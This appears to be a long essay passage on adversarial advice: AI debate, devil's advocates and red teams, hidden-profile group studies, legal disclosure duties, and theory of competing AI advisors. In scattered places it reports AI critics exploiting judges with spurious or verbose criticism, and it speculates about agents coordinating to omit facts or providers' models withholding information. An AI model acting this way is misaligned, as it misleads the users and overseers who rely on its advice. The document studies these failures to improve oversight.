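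A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a more mixed result. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious criticisms as training went on. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy, since the model could already solve most of them. They think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). They may be right, but the two experiments also used different models and training methods, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered. Both used mathematics, where a judge can in principle check the reasoning. A persuasive critic may be harder to resist on a question such as which supplier to choose.

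### A human opponent for an AI advocate

A human expert who argues the other side as a safeguard against a persuasive AI advisor may be badly outmatched. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Being persuasive is different from making a judge accurate, and a human expert with a decisive document could still beat a more fluent machine. But a patient's relative arguing against an AI model that recommends an operation would often have no such document. The relative would be in the position of the opponent in the skill table, and the harm to the patient would depend on how often the AI model was wrong. Another AI model could be a more equal opponent, or could help the relative find and present the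 evidence.

### Ways to make the contest fairer

The most direct remedy is to match the advocates' ability, which is easy in AI debate because one model can play both roles. The critic may also have to keep improving along with the solver. When Kenton and colleagues tried critics that did not train alongside the solver, the results were no better than with no critic. Even when both roles use the same model, one can be easier to win with a given judge, as the critic's was when it won by verbosity. Designers therefore need to compare how often each role wins with how often it should win, given the share of solutions that are correct.

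Courts can make the result of a case depend less on who the lawyers are. Anderson and Heaton suggest detailed checklists for the defense, more work by investigators and other staff, and fuller disclosure before trial. In many American criminal cases, the defense first sees most of the prosecution's witnesses at trial. This gives a large advantage to a lawyer who thinks quickly in cross-examination, and that advantage would shrink if both sides could question the witnesses beforehand.

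A word limit stops an advocate from winning by saying more, but it also removes useful explanation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. A limit does more harm when the opponent's job is to supply missing facts, because it can keep some of them out, as it did when each supplier's advocate could present only four. Limiting the words per fact would discourage padding without keeping facts out, though someone would have to decide what counts as one fact.

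When both sides write at the same time, neither can answer the other until the next round, but the judge still has to read one of them first. Swapping the order for half the judges cancels any advantage from reading order on average, but not in an individual judge's decision. An AI judge can read the same debate in both orders, and nobody should rely on its verdict if it changes with the order.

Judges can also make it harder for an advocate to rely on style by asking what a technical term adds to the argument or which fact supports a claim. Judges in the COVID-19 study could question both the lone consultant and the two debaters, so the study does not show how much the questions helped. Liu and colleagues propose that before choosing a winner, judges work through a checklist of the evidence for each side, the logic of its argument and its replies to objections. In their experiment, judges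 who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons, such as a suspect's motive. The judges who cited physical evidence may have been more careful to begin with, or may have read a story in which that evidence was clearer, so a checklist might produce a smaller gain. A judge who fills it in by copying what the advocates said would gain nothing, like the AI judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments that summarized the disagreement instead of checking who was right.

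## Devil's advocates and red teams

In a lawsuit, the defendant has a reason to answer the plaintiff, because the plaintiff will win if nobody does. Many decisions inside an organization have no such opponent. If all the managers in a company prefer one supplier, none of them has much reason to look for facts that favor another. The company can still appoint an opponent, either a single devil's advocate or a red team, which is a group assigned to attack a plan, assessment or system to find its weaknesses.

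Whoever appoints a critic has to decide who it will be, what the critic may see, when the critic speaks and who must answer. Suppose the company chooses its finance director. If she sees only a memo with the four facts for B, she can question the reasoning but can't supply the missing facts. If she speaks after the managers have announced their choice, they already have a position to defend. And if nobody has to answer her, the managers can sign the contract without addressing her objections.

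In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, the critic must also propose an alternative. A devil's advocate would list the weaknesses of B, while a critic using dialectical inquiry would also make the case for A.

### The Promoter of the Faith

The Catholic Church's original devil's advocate, officially called the Promoter of the Faith, worked under detailed rules. He studied the written evidence about a candidate for sainthood and drew up objections, which the candidate's advocate had to answer. The Promoter might argue, for example, that all the miracles attributed to the candidate were fraudulent. As Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) points out, he was only one safeguard in a process that could take decades or centuries.

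In 1983, Pope John Paul II ended the adversarial role of the devil's advocate. The title remained, but its holder now chaired a panel of theologians, and another official supervised the preparation of the evidence. John Paul canonized 482 people, more than all the popes of the previous four centuries combined, and critics have blamed the change.

Removing the devil's advocate in 1983 explains little of the total of 482 canonizations under John Paul II. About 340 of the 482 saints belonged to three groups of martyrs, from Korea, Vietnam and China, and nearly all of these martyrs had already been beatified, the stage before canonization, under the old rules. The 1983 reform also shortened the waiting period and required fewer miracles, and John Paul wanted saints from more countries. We can't separate the effect of removing the devil's advocate from the effects of these other changes. A higher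 number of canonizations also doesn't show that the Church made more mistakes.

The Church later invited a sincere critic, the journalist Christopher Hitchens, to argue against Mother Teresa, whom he had called a fraud. It heard his argument and decided that it was irrelevant. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who tells this story in Spirituality & Health, guesses that Hitchens improved the scrutiny of the evidence.

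### Whether appointed critics improve decisions

Researchers have compared these techniques for more than 50 years, mostly with business cases. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups work on a strategy case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus, in which members try to agree without assigned opposition. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their decisions.

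In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups with assigned opposition produced significantly better recommendations than their own members did individually, on average, while consensus groups did not. The opposition seems to have helped groups use abilities their members already had.

Later researchers cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as evidence that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve group decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise say that both techniques have improved group performance compared with relying on unchallenged expert advice.

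It is less clear which technique is better. The 1986 experiment favored dialectical inquiry on the quality of assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the opposite with 25 groups, although the groups using devil's advocacy took longer. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favored devil's advocacy while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students and left out leadership, whereas the field studies involved practicing managers with leaders. Either difference could explain the disagreement. It is also harder to tell from field studies what caused a good decision.

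### When each member knows something different

In these experiments, everyone in the group typically received identical information about the case, as Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) point out in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*. A critic could therefore help people think harder about facts they already had, but the experiments did not test whether the critic would bring out facts that the others lacked. This limits how far the results apply to one-sided truthful argument.

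Greitemeyer and colleagues tested this with 28 groups of three students. Each group made four decisions, such as which of three apartments to rent. In three of the decisions, the group's members together had nine facts in favor of the best option and three against it, but each member's sheet listed only three in favor and three against. A worse option looked better on every sheet, with six facts in favor and two against. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the members can find the best option only by combining what they know.

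Half the groups discussed freely. In the other half, each member had to argue for each of the three apartments in turn, for three minutes each. Members rotated because someone who had to defend the same apartment throughout would never reveal anything bad they knew about it.

Groups with assigned advocates mentioned 44 percent of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38 percent in free discussion, and the gap was wider in the later rounds. But their decisions were not significantly better. Across both procedures, groups solved only 7 percent of the hidden profiles. In 74 of 81 cases, they chose the option that most members had preferred before the discussion. The experiment was small and had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement. Still, it shows that a group can hear more of the evidence without changing its decision. The procedure did not require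 members to explain why the new facts should not change their minds.

### Colleagues who really disagree

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, used a similar task to study sincere disagreement. Groups of three chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. In the hidden-profile groups, each member's sheet made the best candidate look slightly worse than the rest. The researchers asked everyone for a private first choice and used the answers to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

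| Members' first choices | Groups that picked the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned more of the facts. Disagreement helped even when every member initially favored a wrong candidate, although choosing at random would have picked the best candidate 25 percent of the time. In these groups, disagreement therefore mostly removed the disadvantage of agreeing on a wrong candidate. It helped much more when someone already favored the best one. Assignment to groups was not fully random, because it depended on people's first choices.

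These results seem better than those for assigned advocates, but the two experiments used different tasks. Four others compared appointed and sincere critics directly.

Nemeth describes two of these experiments in Spirituality & Health. In the earlier one, people discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All the participants preferred a low award. The experimenters scripted the other members' messages, and in some groups one member argued for a high award. The arguments were always the same, but participants learned either that the member believed them or that the experimenter had asked the member to make them. People who faced a sincere dissenter listed a balance of thoughts on both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own position. The experiment measured how many thoughts people had and which side those thoughts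 supported, and the case had no correct award.

In the other experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each person proposed as many solutions as possible. A sincere dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with her assigned position, and one known to believe it. The experimenters scored the solutions, and participants did not have to choose one.

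Part of the difference may be reasonable, because a sincere objection is itself evidence. Suppose a sincere colleague objects to 60 percent of bad plans and 20 percent of good ones. Even before she gives any reasons, her objection has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the plan being bad. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so his objection has a ratio of 1, and the managers can learn only from his arguments. But this can't explain the whole result, because people also did worse with the devil's advocate they knew to be sincere. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part, since they can't persuade him to change position.

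In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others were split, and some groups of each kind had a devil's advocate. The researchers measured whether groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they already favored. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than a devil's advocate did.

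Real disagreement and a devil's advocate can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups with both had a weaker tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action.

None of these four experiments compared the two kinds of critic on a question with a known answer. They are good evidence that a sincere dissenter changes how people think and search for information more than an appointed one does, but weaker evidence that she makes the decision more accurate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues remark about such research that more creative solutions are not necessarily better.

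### Team B

A sincere, well-informed critic can still be wrong. In 1976, after pressure from a presidential advisory board, CIA director George H. W. Bush let outside experts challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet military power. They formed three panels and had access to the same secret intelligence as the agency's analysts. The panel now known as Team B, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, examined Soviet strategic objectives. Its members already believed that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat, and they concluded that it was.

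Some of their complaints about method were reasonable. They thought the analysts counted weapons without asking what Soviet leaders wanted them for, and assumed those leaders reasoned as Americans did. But several of their own judgments were badly wrong. They said the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. They also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested one might exist anyway.

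Team B's reasoning about submarines resembles that of the skeptical buyer who treats a seller's silence as bad news. The buyer's inference is sound only because she knows that a certificate exists. Team B did not know whether a system existed, so the lack of evidence could equally mean that there was nothing to find.

A Senate committee later criticized the panel for representing only one segment of opinion. Pipes's defenders reply that the panel was right about Soviet ambitions, which are harder to check than a count of bombers. The exercise set two assessments against each other without a neutral judge who could investigate their differences. A red team whose members all lean the same way is another advocate, so its report needs an opponent too.

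### Israel's contrary-assessment unit

Israeli military intelligence has a small department whose job is to challenge the prevailing view. It dates from the reforms that followed the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. Israelis often call it *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "on the contrary". According to a 2007 paper by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the intelligence research division, its experienced officers criticized other departments' work and wrote papers on unlikely dangers. These papers went directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision makers.

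On October 7, 2023, Hamas surprised Israel again. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the department had warned several times in the preceding weeks against assuming that Hamas did not want a war. The reports suggest that his superiors heard a contrary view and did not act on it, though they do not establish that he predicted the attack itself. A general warning would not have told commanders where to put their troops.

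A sincere dissenter had no more success. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit had warned that July that a Hamas exercise closely matched a captured plan for a mass assault. A colonel praised her work but called the scenario imaginary.

An official who ignores such a department may be making a reasonable guess. If the department writes 20 contrary papers a year and one is right, an official who dismisses all 20 will be right 95 percent of the time but may still miss a catastrophe. A better response would be to ask what other evidence should exist if a paper were right, and then send someone to look for it. That takes far fewer resources than mobilizing an army after every warning.

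### Language models as critics

Language models make critics easy to appoint. In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gave groups an AI recommendation and a language model that played devil's advocate, challenging either the recommendation or the group's majority opinion. They found some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on it. The critic usually did not make the task feel like much more work.

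In 2025, Soohwan Lee and colleagues described a system in which a model, acting as devil's advocate, presents the views of a group's minority. A junior employee could use it to raise a sincere objection anonymously. But the others would hear the objection from an assigned critic, so the design could lose the benefit, seen in Nemeth's experiments, of hearing dissent from someone who believes it.

The AI critic in Elasky and colleagues' 2026 experiments could agree with a solution, so its objections were informative in themselves. Training a critic only to win can remove this advantage. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic trained this way almost stopped confirming correct solutions.

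Often the critic is the same AI model that wrote the proposal, given different instructions. This avoids some of the difficulties human critics face, because the model has no career to protect and the user can give it the whole file. If the first copy recommended supplier B because it overlooked a delivery record on page 40, a second copy told to look for objections may find the record. But no instruction will help it find a record that isn't in the file, and copies of one model may overlook the same things.

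Telling a model to criticize a plan may also change the emphasis of its answer more than the substance, as happened when Giannouris and colleagues gave models an institutional role. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that models were more persuasive when defending positions they already held, so a model that favors the plan may argue against it less well.

A user can learn more by first asking several fresh copies to assess the plan without telling them which side to take. If most object, that is some evidence against the plan, though less than the same number of independent reviewers would provide. Objections from copies told to object can still be useful, but only for the facts and reasoning they contain.

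### Conditions for a useful critic

The critic needs at least the same information as the people who made the proposal. In hidden-profile experiments, even groups that want the right answer usually miss it if the decisive facts stay with separate members. An outside critic therefore needs access to the raw file, including the evidence that the proposal left out, and permission to question the people who gathered it.

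The critic also needs protection from being penalized. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, argues that devil's advocates often fail to challenge the consensus vigorously because they have little to gain by it. They may also have something to lose if the managers whose plan they attack decide their promotions. There is little direct evidence that critics need this protection. The dissenter in Nemeth's second experiment was an accomplice who read from a script and risked nothing, so the results do not show how an employee would behave under real pressure.

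Decision-makers should have to reply to the objections that a devil's advocate or red team raises. In the three experiments of *Biased information search in homogeneous groups*, groups whose members agreed and were moderately confident looked mostly for supporting information when they expected to give reasons for their decision. When they expected to have to refute counterarguments, their search was balanced or even favored conflicting information. A company that only asks its managers to justify their choice may therefore make the bias worse.

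In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth discusses an investment firm where, after a decision to buy a stock, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then has to defend the memo under questioning. Nemeth regards this as close to sincere dissent because the writer has to think the objections through.

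In the same three experiments, a duty to reply did not help highly confident groups, which looked for supporting information whether they expected to give reasons or to refute objections. When a group is that sure of itself, someone outside it should decide whether its reply is good enough.

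## Considerations that no advocate wants to raise

Advocates raise points that help their own side, so two well-informed opponents with plenty of time may both leave out a point that matters to the judge but helps neither of them. This violates Milgrom and Roberts's condition that, whatever the truth is, someone wants it known.

### Why both sides stay silent

Sometimes the same fact would hurt both sides, so neither wants to raise it. Suppose a homeowner sues a builder over a leaking extension. They disagree about who caused the leak, but both know that the extension never had a building permit. If the court found out, the homeowner might have to tear the extension down and the builder might lose his license.

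The best option may also have no advocate. A patient with a slow-growing tumor consults a surgeon, who recommends an operation, and a radiotherapist, who recommends radiation. Each can explain the drawbacks of the other's treatment. But neither has a professional interest in proposing to monitor the tumor for a year, even if that would be better.

Advocates also have little reason to mention harm to people outside the dispute. When a power company and a factory argue before a regulator about the price of electricity from a new plant, neither gains by mentioning that the plant's smoke will drift over a village. The villagers would mention it if they knew about the hearing.

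Opposing advocates can also come to share an interest in leaving something out. Suppose lawyers sue a bank on behalf of a million customers over an unlawful $40 fee, and the two sides agree to a settlement that gives each customer a $5 voucher and the lawyers $8 million. An American judge has to approve the settlement, but both sides want her approval, and neither will point out how little the customers are getting. AI agents that communicate or deal with each other repeatedly might likewise coordinate on what to leave out.

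Finally, the way a question is framed can keep a relevant fact from coming up. Suppose a city council asks one engineer to argue for a steel bridge and another to argue for a concrete one. Both know that a planned bypass will take away most of the traffic, and either would say so if the council asked whether it needs a bridge. But the bypass doesn't favor steel or concrete, so neither engineer mentions it. AI debates carry the same risk when the experimenter gives each debater one of two answers to defend.

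The council can solve its problem by asking a better question, because the engineers have nothing to hide. The homeowner and the builder would still have a reason to conceal the missing permit. (Advisors may also omit the same fact because similar training left them all unaware of it, which is a matter of ignorance rather than reluctance.)

### When biased advisors add up to an honest one

A user might still get good advice from advisors who all have their own aims, if the advisors' biases cancel out. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens.

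In their model, a user called Alice must choose an action, *a*, whose value to her depends on facts, *y*, that she doesn't fully know. Her utility, *u*(*a*, *y*), measures how good the result is for her. Each AI advisor has its own utility, *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*), which may reflect its provider's commercial interests. The advisors satisfy the condition of "market alignment" if there are weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state of the facts

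|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

If ε is small, some weighted mixture of the advisors' interests nearly matches Alice's, even if no single advisor's interests come close. Alice doesn't need to know the weights.

The providers first fix how their models will respond in any conversation, as a company does when it releases a model. Alice learns how the models behave and then decides how to use them. The results apply in equilibrium.

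Suppose any provider could switch to a model that serves Alice perfectly, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching, so the switch doesn't advance a weighted mixture of their interests either. That mixture nearly matches Alice's interests, so she can't gain much from the switch. She must therefore already be doing almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned advisor. The shortfall is at most 2ε because the proof substitutes the mixture for her interests twice.

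Collina and colleagues prove three main results, which make different assumptions about Alice:

- Alice consults every advisor and draws the right conclusions. If a perfectly aligned advisor could lead her to the best action, given everything she and the advisors know, she gets within 2ε of that outcome in every equilibrium.
- Alice honestly reports her current estimate of each action's value in every round, and then usually but not always picks the action that looks best. A perfectly aligned advisor now only has to give her good estimates. Her information and the advisors' must also be substitutes, which roughly means that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Besides 2ε, she loses something to errors in her estimates and to her occasional worse choices.
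- Alice tries all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best on average. The 2ε guarantee then needs nothing beyond market alignment, because she would pick any provider that switched to a perfectly aligned model.

The second guarantee may require very long conversations. The paper's formulas give an upper limit of about 180 trillion rounds to get estimates within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, for three possible actions and with 95 percent probability. Real conversations might need far fewer.

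The providers also have to take one another into account. Collina and colleagues give the example of a prosecutor and a defense lawyer whose interests add up exactly to the judge's, but who each advise her as if the other didn't exist. The defendant has a two-thirds chance of being guilty. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who heard only from him would convict anyway. The defense lawyer's evidence leads her to acquit every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. She is right two thirds of the time, as she would be if she convicted everyone. If the lawyers responded to each other as the theory assumes, she would always be right.

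### A patient who needs neither drug

In one of the paper's examples, a doctor consults models that drug companies built or sponsored. Each model prefers better treatment, other things being equal, but also favors its own company's drug. Since each drug has only one manufacturer, these biases cancel out if all the relevant companies take part. They may not cancel out if the patient would be better off without any drug.

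Suppose a patient would gain 6 from taking no drug, 5 from drug A and 4 from drug B. She doesn't have these figures, but both manufacturers' models do. Each firm values her health as she does but gains an extra 3 if she takes its drug.

| Choice | Value to the patient | Value to firm A | Value to firm B | Average of the two firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Drug A | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
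| Drug B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |

The firms' biases cancel out in a comparison of the two drugs, since the firms' average is 1.5 above the patient's value for both. But neither firm adds anything to the value of taking no drug, so their average ranks drug A above taking no drug, even though taking no drug is best for the patient.

Changing the firms' weights can't make taking no drug strictly best. If firm A has weight *w*, drug A is worth 5 + 3*w* under the mixture and drug B is worth 7 − 3*w*, while taking no drug stays at 6. Taking no drug therefore beats drug A only if *w* is less than one third, and beats drug B only if *w* is more than one third.

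The smallest possible ε here is 0.75, so the theorem guarantees only that the patient will lose no more than 1.5 on average. She loses 1 if she takes drug A, which is within that bound, so the theorem does not guarantee that she will learn she needs no drug.

That doesn't prove that competition fails, because either firm could have a reason to tell her the truth. If she is about to take drug A, firm B would rather she took nothing, because it would get 6 instead of 5. If she is about to take drug B, firm A would also rather she took nothing, because it would get 6 instead of 4.

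A stronger shared bias could remove that reason. Suppose each firm adds 4 when a patient takes its own drug, and many such patients are split evenly between the two drugs. Each firm then averages 6.5 per patient, compared with 6 if the patients took nothing, so neither would gain by telling them they need no drug.

Another biased advisor could restore the guarantee by offsetting the bias the two firms share. Suppose the original firms, which each add 3 for their own drug, are joined by an insurer that values the patient's health as she does but adds 3 if she takes no drug. The average of the three interests is then 7 for no drug, 6 for drug A and 5 for drug B. Each average is exactly 1 more than the patient's own value, so the smallest possible ε is zero.

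Even a perfect guarantee would cover only the patient's own interests. If a drug helped her but bred resistant bacteria that could infect other people, an advisor perfectly aligned with her would care about that risk only as much as she did.

A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends the theory to many users with different interests. A similar condition protects every user if each provider can offer each user a different model, but the guarantee can fail if a provider must offer everyone the same one. The provider may then withhold information because it dislikes what some users would do with it, even if withholding it hurts every user. The paper constructs a case in which the models reveal essentially nothing useful. A stricter condition, with some further assumptions, restores the guarantee, but adding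 a single user can break it again.

### Testing the theory

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of advisors matches a user better than any single advisor does. For 1,000 moral scenarios, a language model told to judge like an ordinary person stood in for the user, and 100 reworded versions of those instructions produced the advisors. For films, the average human rating stood in for the user. The best weighted mixture had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single advisor's on the moral scenarios and about 75 percent lower on films. A simple average did worse than the best single advisor on films. With nine language models as advisors, the best mixture also came closer than any single model to the opinions of real survey respondents.

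These results make the condition more plausible, but they measure average error, while the theorems need a limit on the largest error for any action. Most of the differences between the 100 advisors came from wording, and none of the advisors had a commercial incentive. If a hundred models shared a bias toward prescribing, the patient would still have no advocate for taking no medication.

In the other experiments, Collina and colleagues calculated what happens when a user picks one advisor, using three small tables of payoffs with up to five or six advisors in each. The user's payoff in her worst equilibrium was never below the predicted bound and sometimes equaled it. In most cases, going from one advisor to two helped her significantly. These calculations don't show how real companies or models would behave. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibria are hard to compute and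 that the theory assumes the user draws correct conclusions from what she learns.

### Duties to disclose unfavorable facts

Courts have several remedies that don't depend on an opponent's self-interest. For example, when a lawyer appears before a judge without the other party, perhaps to ask for an emergency order, the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(d) requires her to disclose all the material facts she knows and the judge needs, "whether or not the facts are adverse." *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that the judge depends entirely on her because nobody else is there to supply contrary facts.

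The duty covers only what the lawyer knows. The Texas version, *Rule 3.03 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, also exempts privileged facts, such as those a client has told her in confidence. Under the rule that the North Dakota Courts publish, a lawyer must volunteer adverse facts only when the other party is absent. When both parties are present, she must still disclose controlling legal authority against her client if her opponent hasn't, but the opponent is expected to supply the adverse facts. Neither the homeowner's lawyer nor the builder's would therefore have to volunteer that there was no permit.

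American prosecutors have a broader duty. Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), they have had to give the defense any favorable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment. But the prosecution decides what is material, and the defense may never learn what was withheld. The evidence also goes to the defense rather than to the judge, so the court may never hear it if it would embarrass the defendant as well.

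Even a strict duty can fail when nobody checks. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears secret government requests to monitor suspected foreign agents, usually with no one arguing against them. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. For example, the FBI had not told the court that another US agency had approved Page as a contact and that he had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers.

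### Bringing in someone else

A court can also hear from an amicus curiae, someone who is not a party to the case. Since 2015, the surveillance court has had to appoint one when a request raises a new or significant legal question, unless it decides the appointment would be inappropriate. Routine requests usually go ahead without one.

In ordinary courts, most friends of the court are volunteers. An environmental group could describe the harm to the village, but only if it knew about the case and could afford to take part. Many volunteers are also advocates with their own agendas. The law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Amicus Briefs* (2020) adds that they must offer something new while staying within the issues the parties have framed. This makes them less useful when the framing is the problem.

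A court can appoint a guardian to investigate and speak for a child's interests, as often happens in neglect cases. The guardian may misjudge what is best for the child, or the child may disagree with the guardian. The court also has to know who needs representing, which is easier with a couple's children than with everyone who may someday live near a power plant.

Federal judges may also appoint their own experts, although they rarely do. An expert with no client could tell the city council that it doesn't need a bridge. But if the council asked him just to compare steel with concrete, he might answer only that question.

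### Judges who raise the point themselves

A judge who notices a gap could ask about it. In the United States, the principle of party presentation limits how far she can pursue issues the parties didn't raise, as the Supreme Court's *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020) shows.

Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, an immigration consultant, charged clients more than $6,000 each for applications that she knew could not put them on a path to lawful residence. A jury convicted her under a law against encouraging people to stay in the country illegally. She argued that the law didn't cover her conduct, or that the Constitution protected it. The appeals court invited three outside organizations to argue a different question, whether the law was invalid because it restricted too much protected speech by other people. The court gave them 20 minutes to argue and her lawyer 10, then struck down the law. It worried,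 for example, that a grandmother might break the law by urging her grandchild to stay.

The appeals court had used friends of the court to raise a possible harm to unrepresented people. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned its decision, reasoning that the parties should frame the issues and the court should be a neutral arbiter. But it called this principle "supple, not ironclad" and said courts may sometimes take modest initiative, such as correcting a party's obvious miscalculation of a deadline. It also listed recent cases in which it had itself requested further arguments or appointed friends of the court.

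In 2023, the Supreme Court considered the point about other people's speech in the case of another defendant, Helaman Hansen, who had raised it himself. The Court read the law narrowly and rejected the point by 7 votes to 2. A point that nobody raises in one case may thus come up in a later one, if someone then has a reason to raise it. A judge's own idea may also turn out to be wrong once it has been fully argued.

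The U.S. Supreme Court has since enforced the principle twice more. In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), a juror in a murder trial had visited the crime scene and told the other jurors about it. The two sides agreed to dismiss him and continue with 11 jurors, who convicted Jeremiah Sweeney. Sweeney later complained only that his lawyer should have had the whole jury questioned. An appeals court ordered a new trial on a broader ground that he had never raised. The Supreme Court reversed, partly because the state had had no chance to respond. In May 2026, it reversed the same appeals court for sending a case back for fact-finding on a theory no party had raised, as Vladeck explains in *Bonus 230*. Little asks in *Party presentation* whether this is a "mysterious new rule".

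A judge can avoid surprising the parties by raising a point early and giving both sides time to answer. But Sineneng-Smith's lawyer and the government could reply to the outside organizations, and the Supreme Court still objected that the judges had taken over the case. The principle of party presentation therefore also protects the parties' control over their dispute, and outsiders may be worse off as a result.

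### Remedies for AI advisors

Most of these legal remedies have a possible counterpart for AI advisors.

| Legal remedy | Possible AI counterpart | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to state adverse facts when no opponent is present | A model advising alone must give the strongest considerations against its advice | Facts the model doesn't know |
| Prosecutor's duty to disclose | The opposing model gets every document and search result the first model used | Facts that neither model wants to mention |
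| Friend of the court | A model with no assigned side looks for what the others left out | Omissions it shares with them |
| Guardian | A model speaks for other people whom the decision affects | People nobody thought to include |
| Court-appointed expert | The user or a regulator pays for a neutral report | Anything outside the question it answers |

The duty to state adverse facts is probably the most widely useful, because a user who consults only one model is like a judge who hears only one lawyer. An auditor could test whether a model complies by giving it a long file with known facts on both sides and checking which appear in its advice, much as Giannouris and colleagues did with six facts.

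A developer can also allow more answers. The patient's advisors could include one that argues for no treatment, and the developer could let either model in a debate defend "neither" instead of its assigned answer.

Users are also freer than American judges to raise points themselves. A patient does not have to be neutral toward the drug firms, so she can ask what would happen if she did nothing, who else the decision would affect and which options nobody has mentioned. An AI judge whose verdicts train other models should be more careful, because a point it thinks of on its own may be wrong. It could let both debaters reply to the point before it decides.

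Asking the question doesn't ensure a helpful answer. If the patient asks both firms' models whether she needs a drug at all, each could truthfully reply that most people with her condition benefit from treatment, even if she is one of the exceptions.

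## Polling independent advisors or making them argue

Someone with several advisors can collect their answers separately and combine them, which is useful when the advisors make different mistakes. Another option is to let the advisors read and answer one another, which is useful when they know different things. Neither method requires anyone to argue for an assigned side.

### What averaging removes

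Suppose five builders estimate the cost of repairing a roof. One misreads a measurement and another allows too much time for the work. Mistakes like these raise some estimates and lower others, so they tend to cancel out in the average. But if all five use the same outdated price list, every estimate is too low, and so is the average.

The error correlation, r, measures how closely the advisors' errors move together. It is 0 if knowing one advisor's error would not help predict another's, and 1 if they always miss by the same amount. For k equally good advisors whose errors all correlate at r,

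error variance of the average = error variance of one advisor × (r + (1 − r)/k)

The formula treats each error as the sum of a shared part, with a fraction r of the variance, and a private part, with the rest. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models the errors of language models the same way. Averaging divides the variance of the private part by k but leaves the shared part unchanged. The table shows how much of a single advisor's error variance remains after averaging.

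| Number of advisors | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The typical error is the square root of the variance. If each builder is typically off by $1,000, the average of five is off by about $450 when r is 0 and $825 when r is 0.6. Dividing 1 by a figure in the table gives the number of independent advisors whose average would be equally accurate. For five advisors with a correlation of 0.6, that number is about one and a half.

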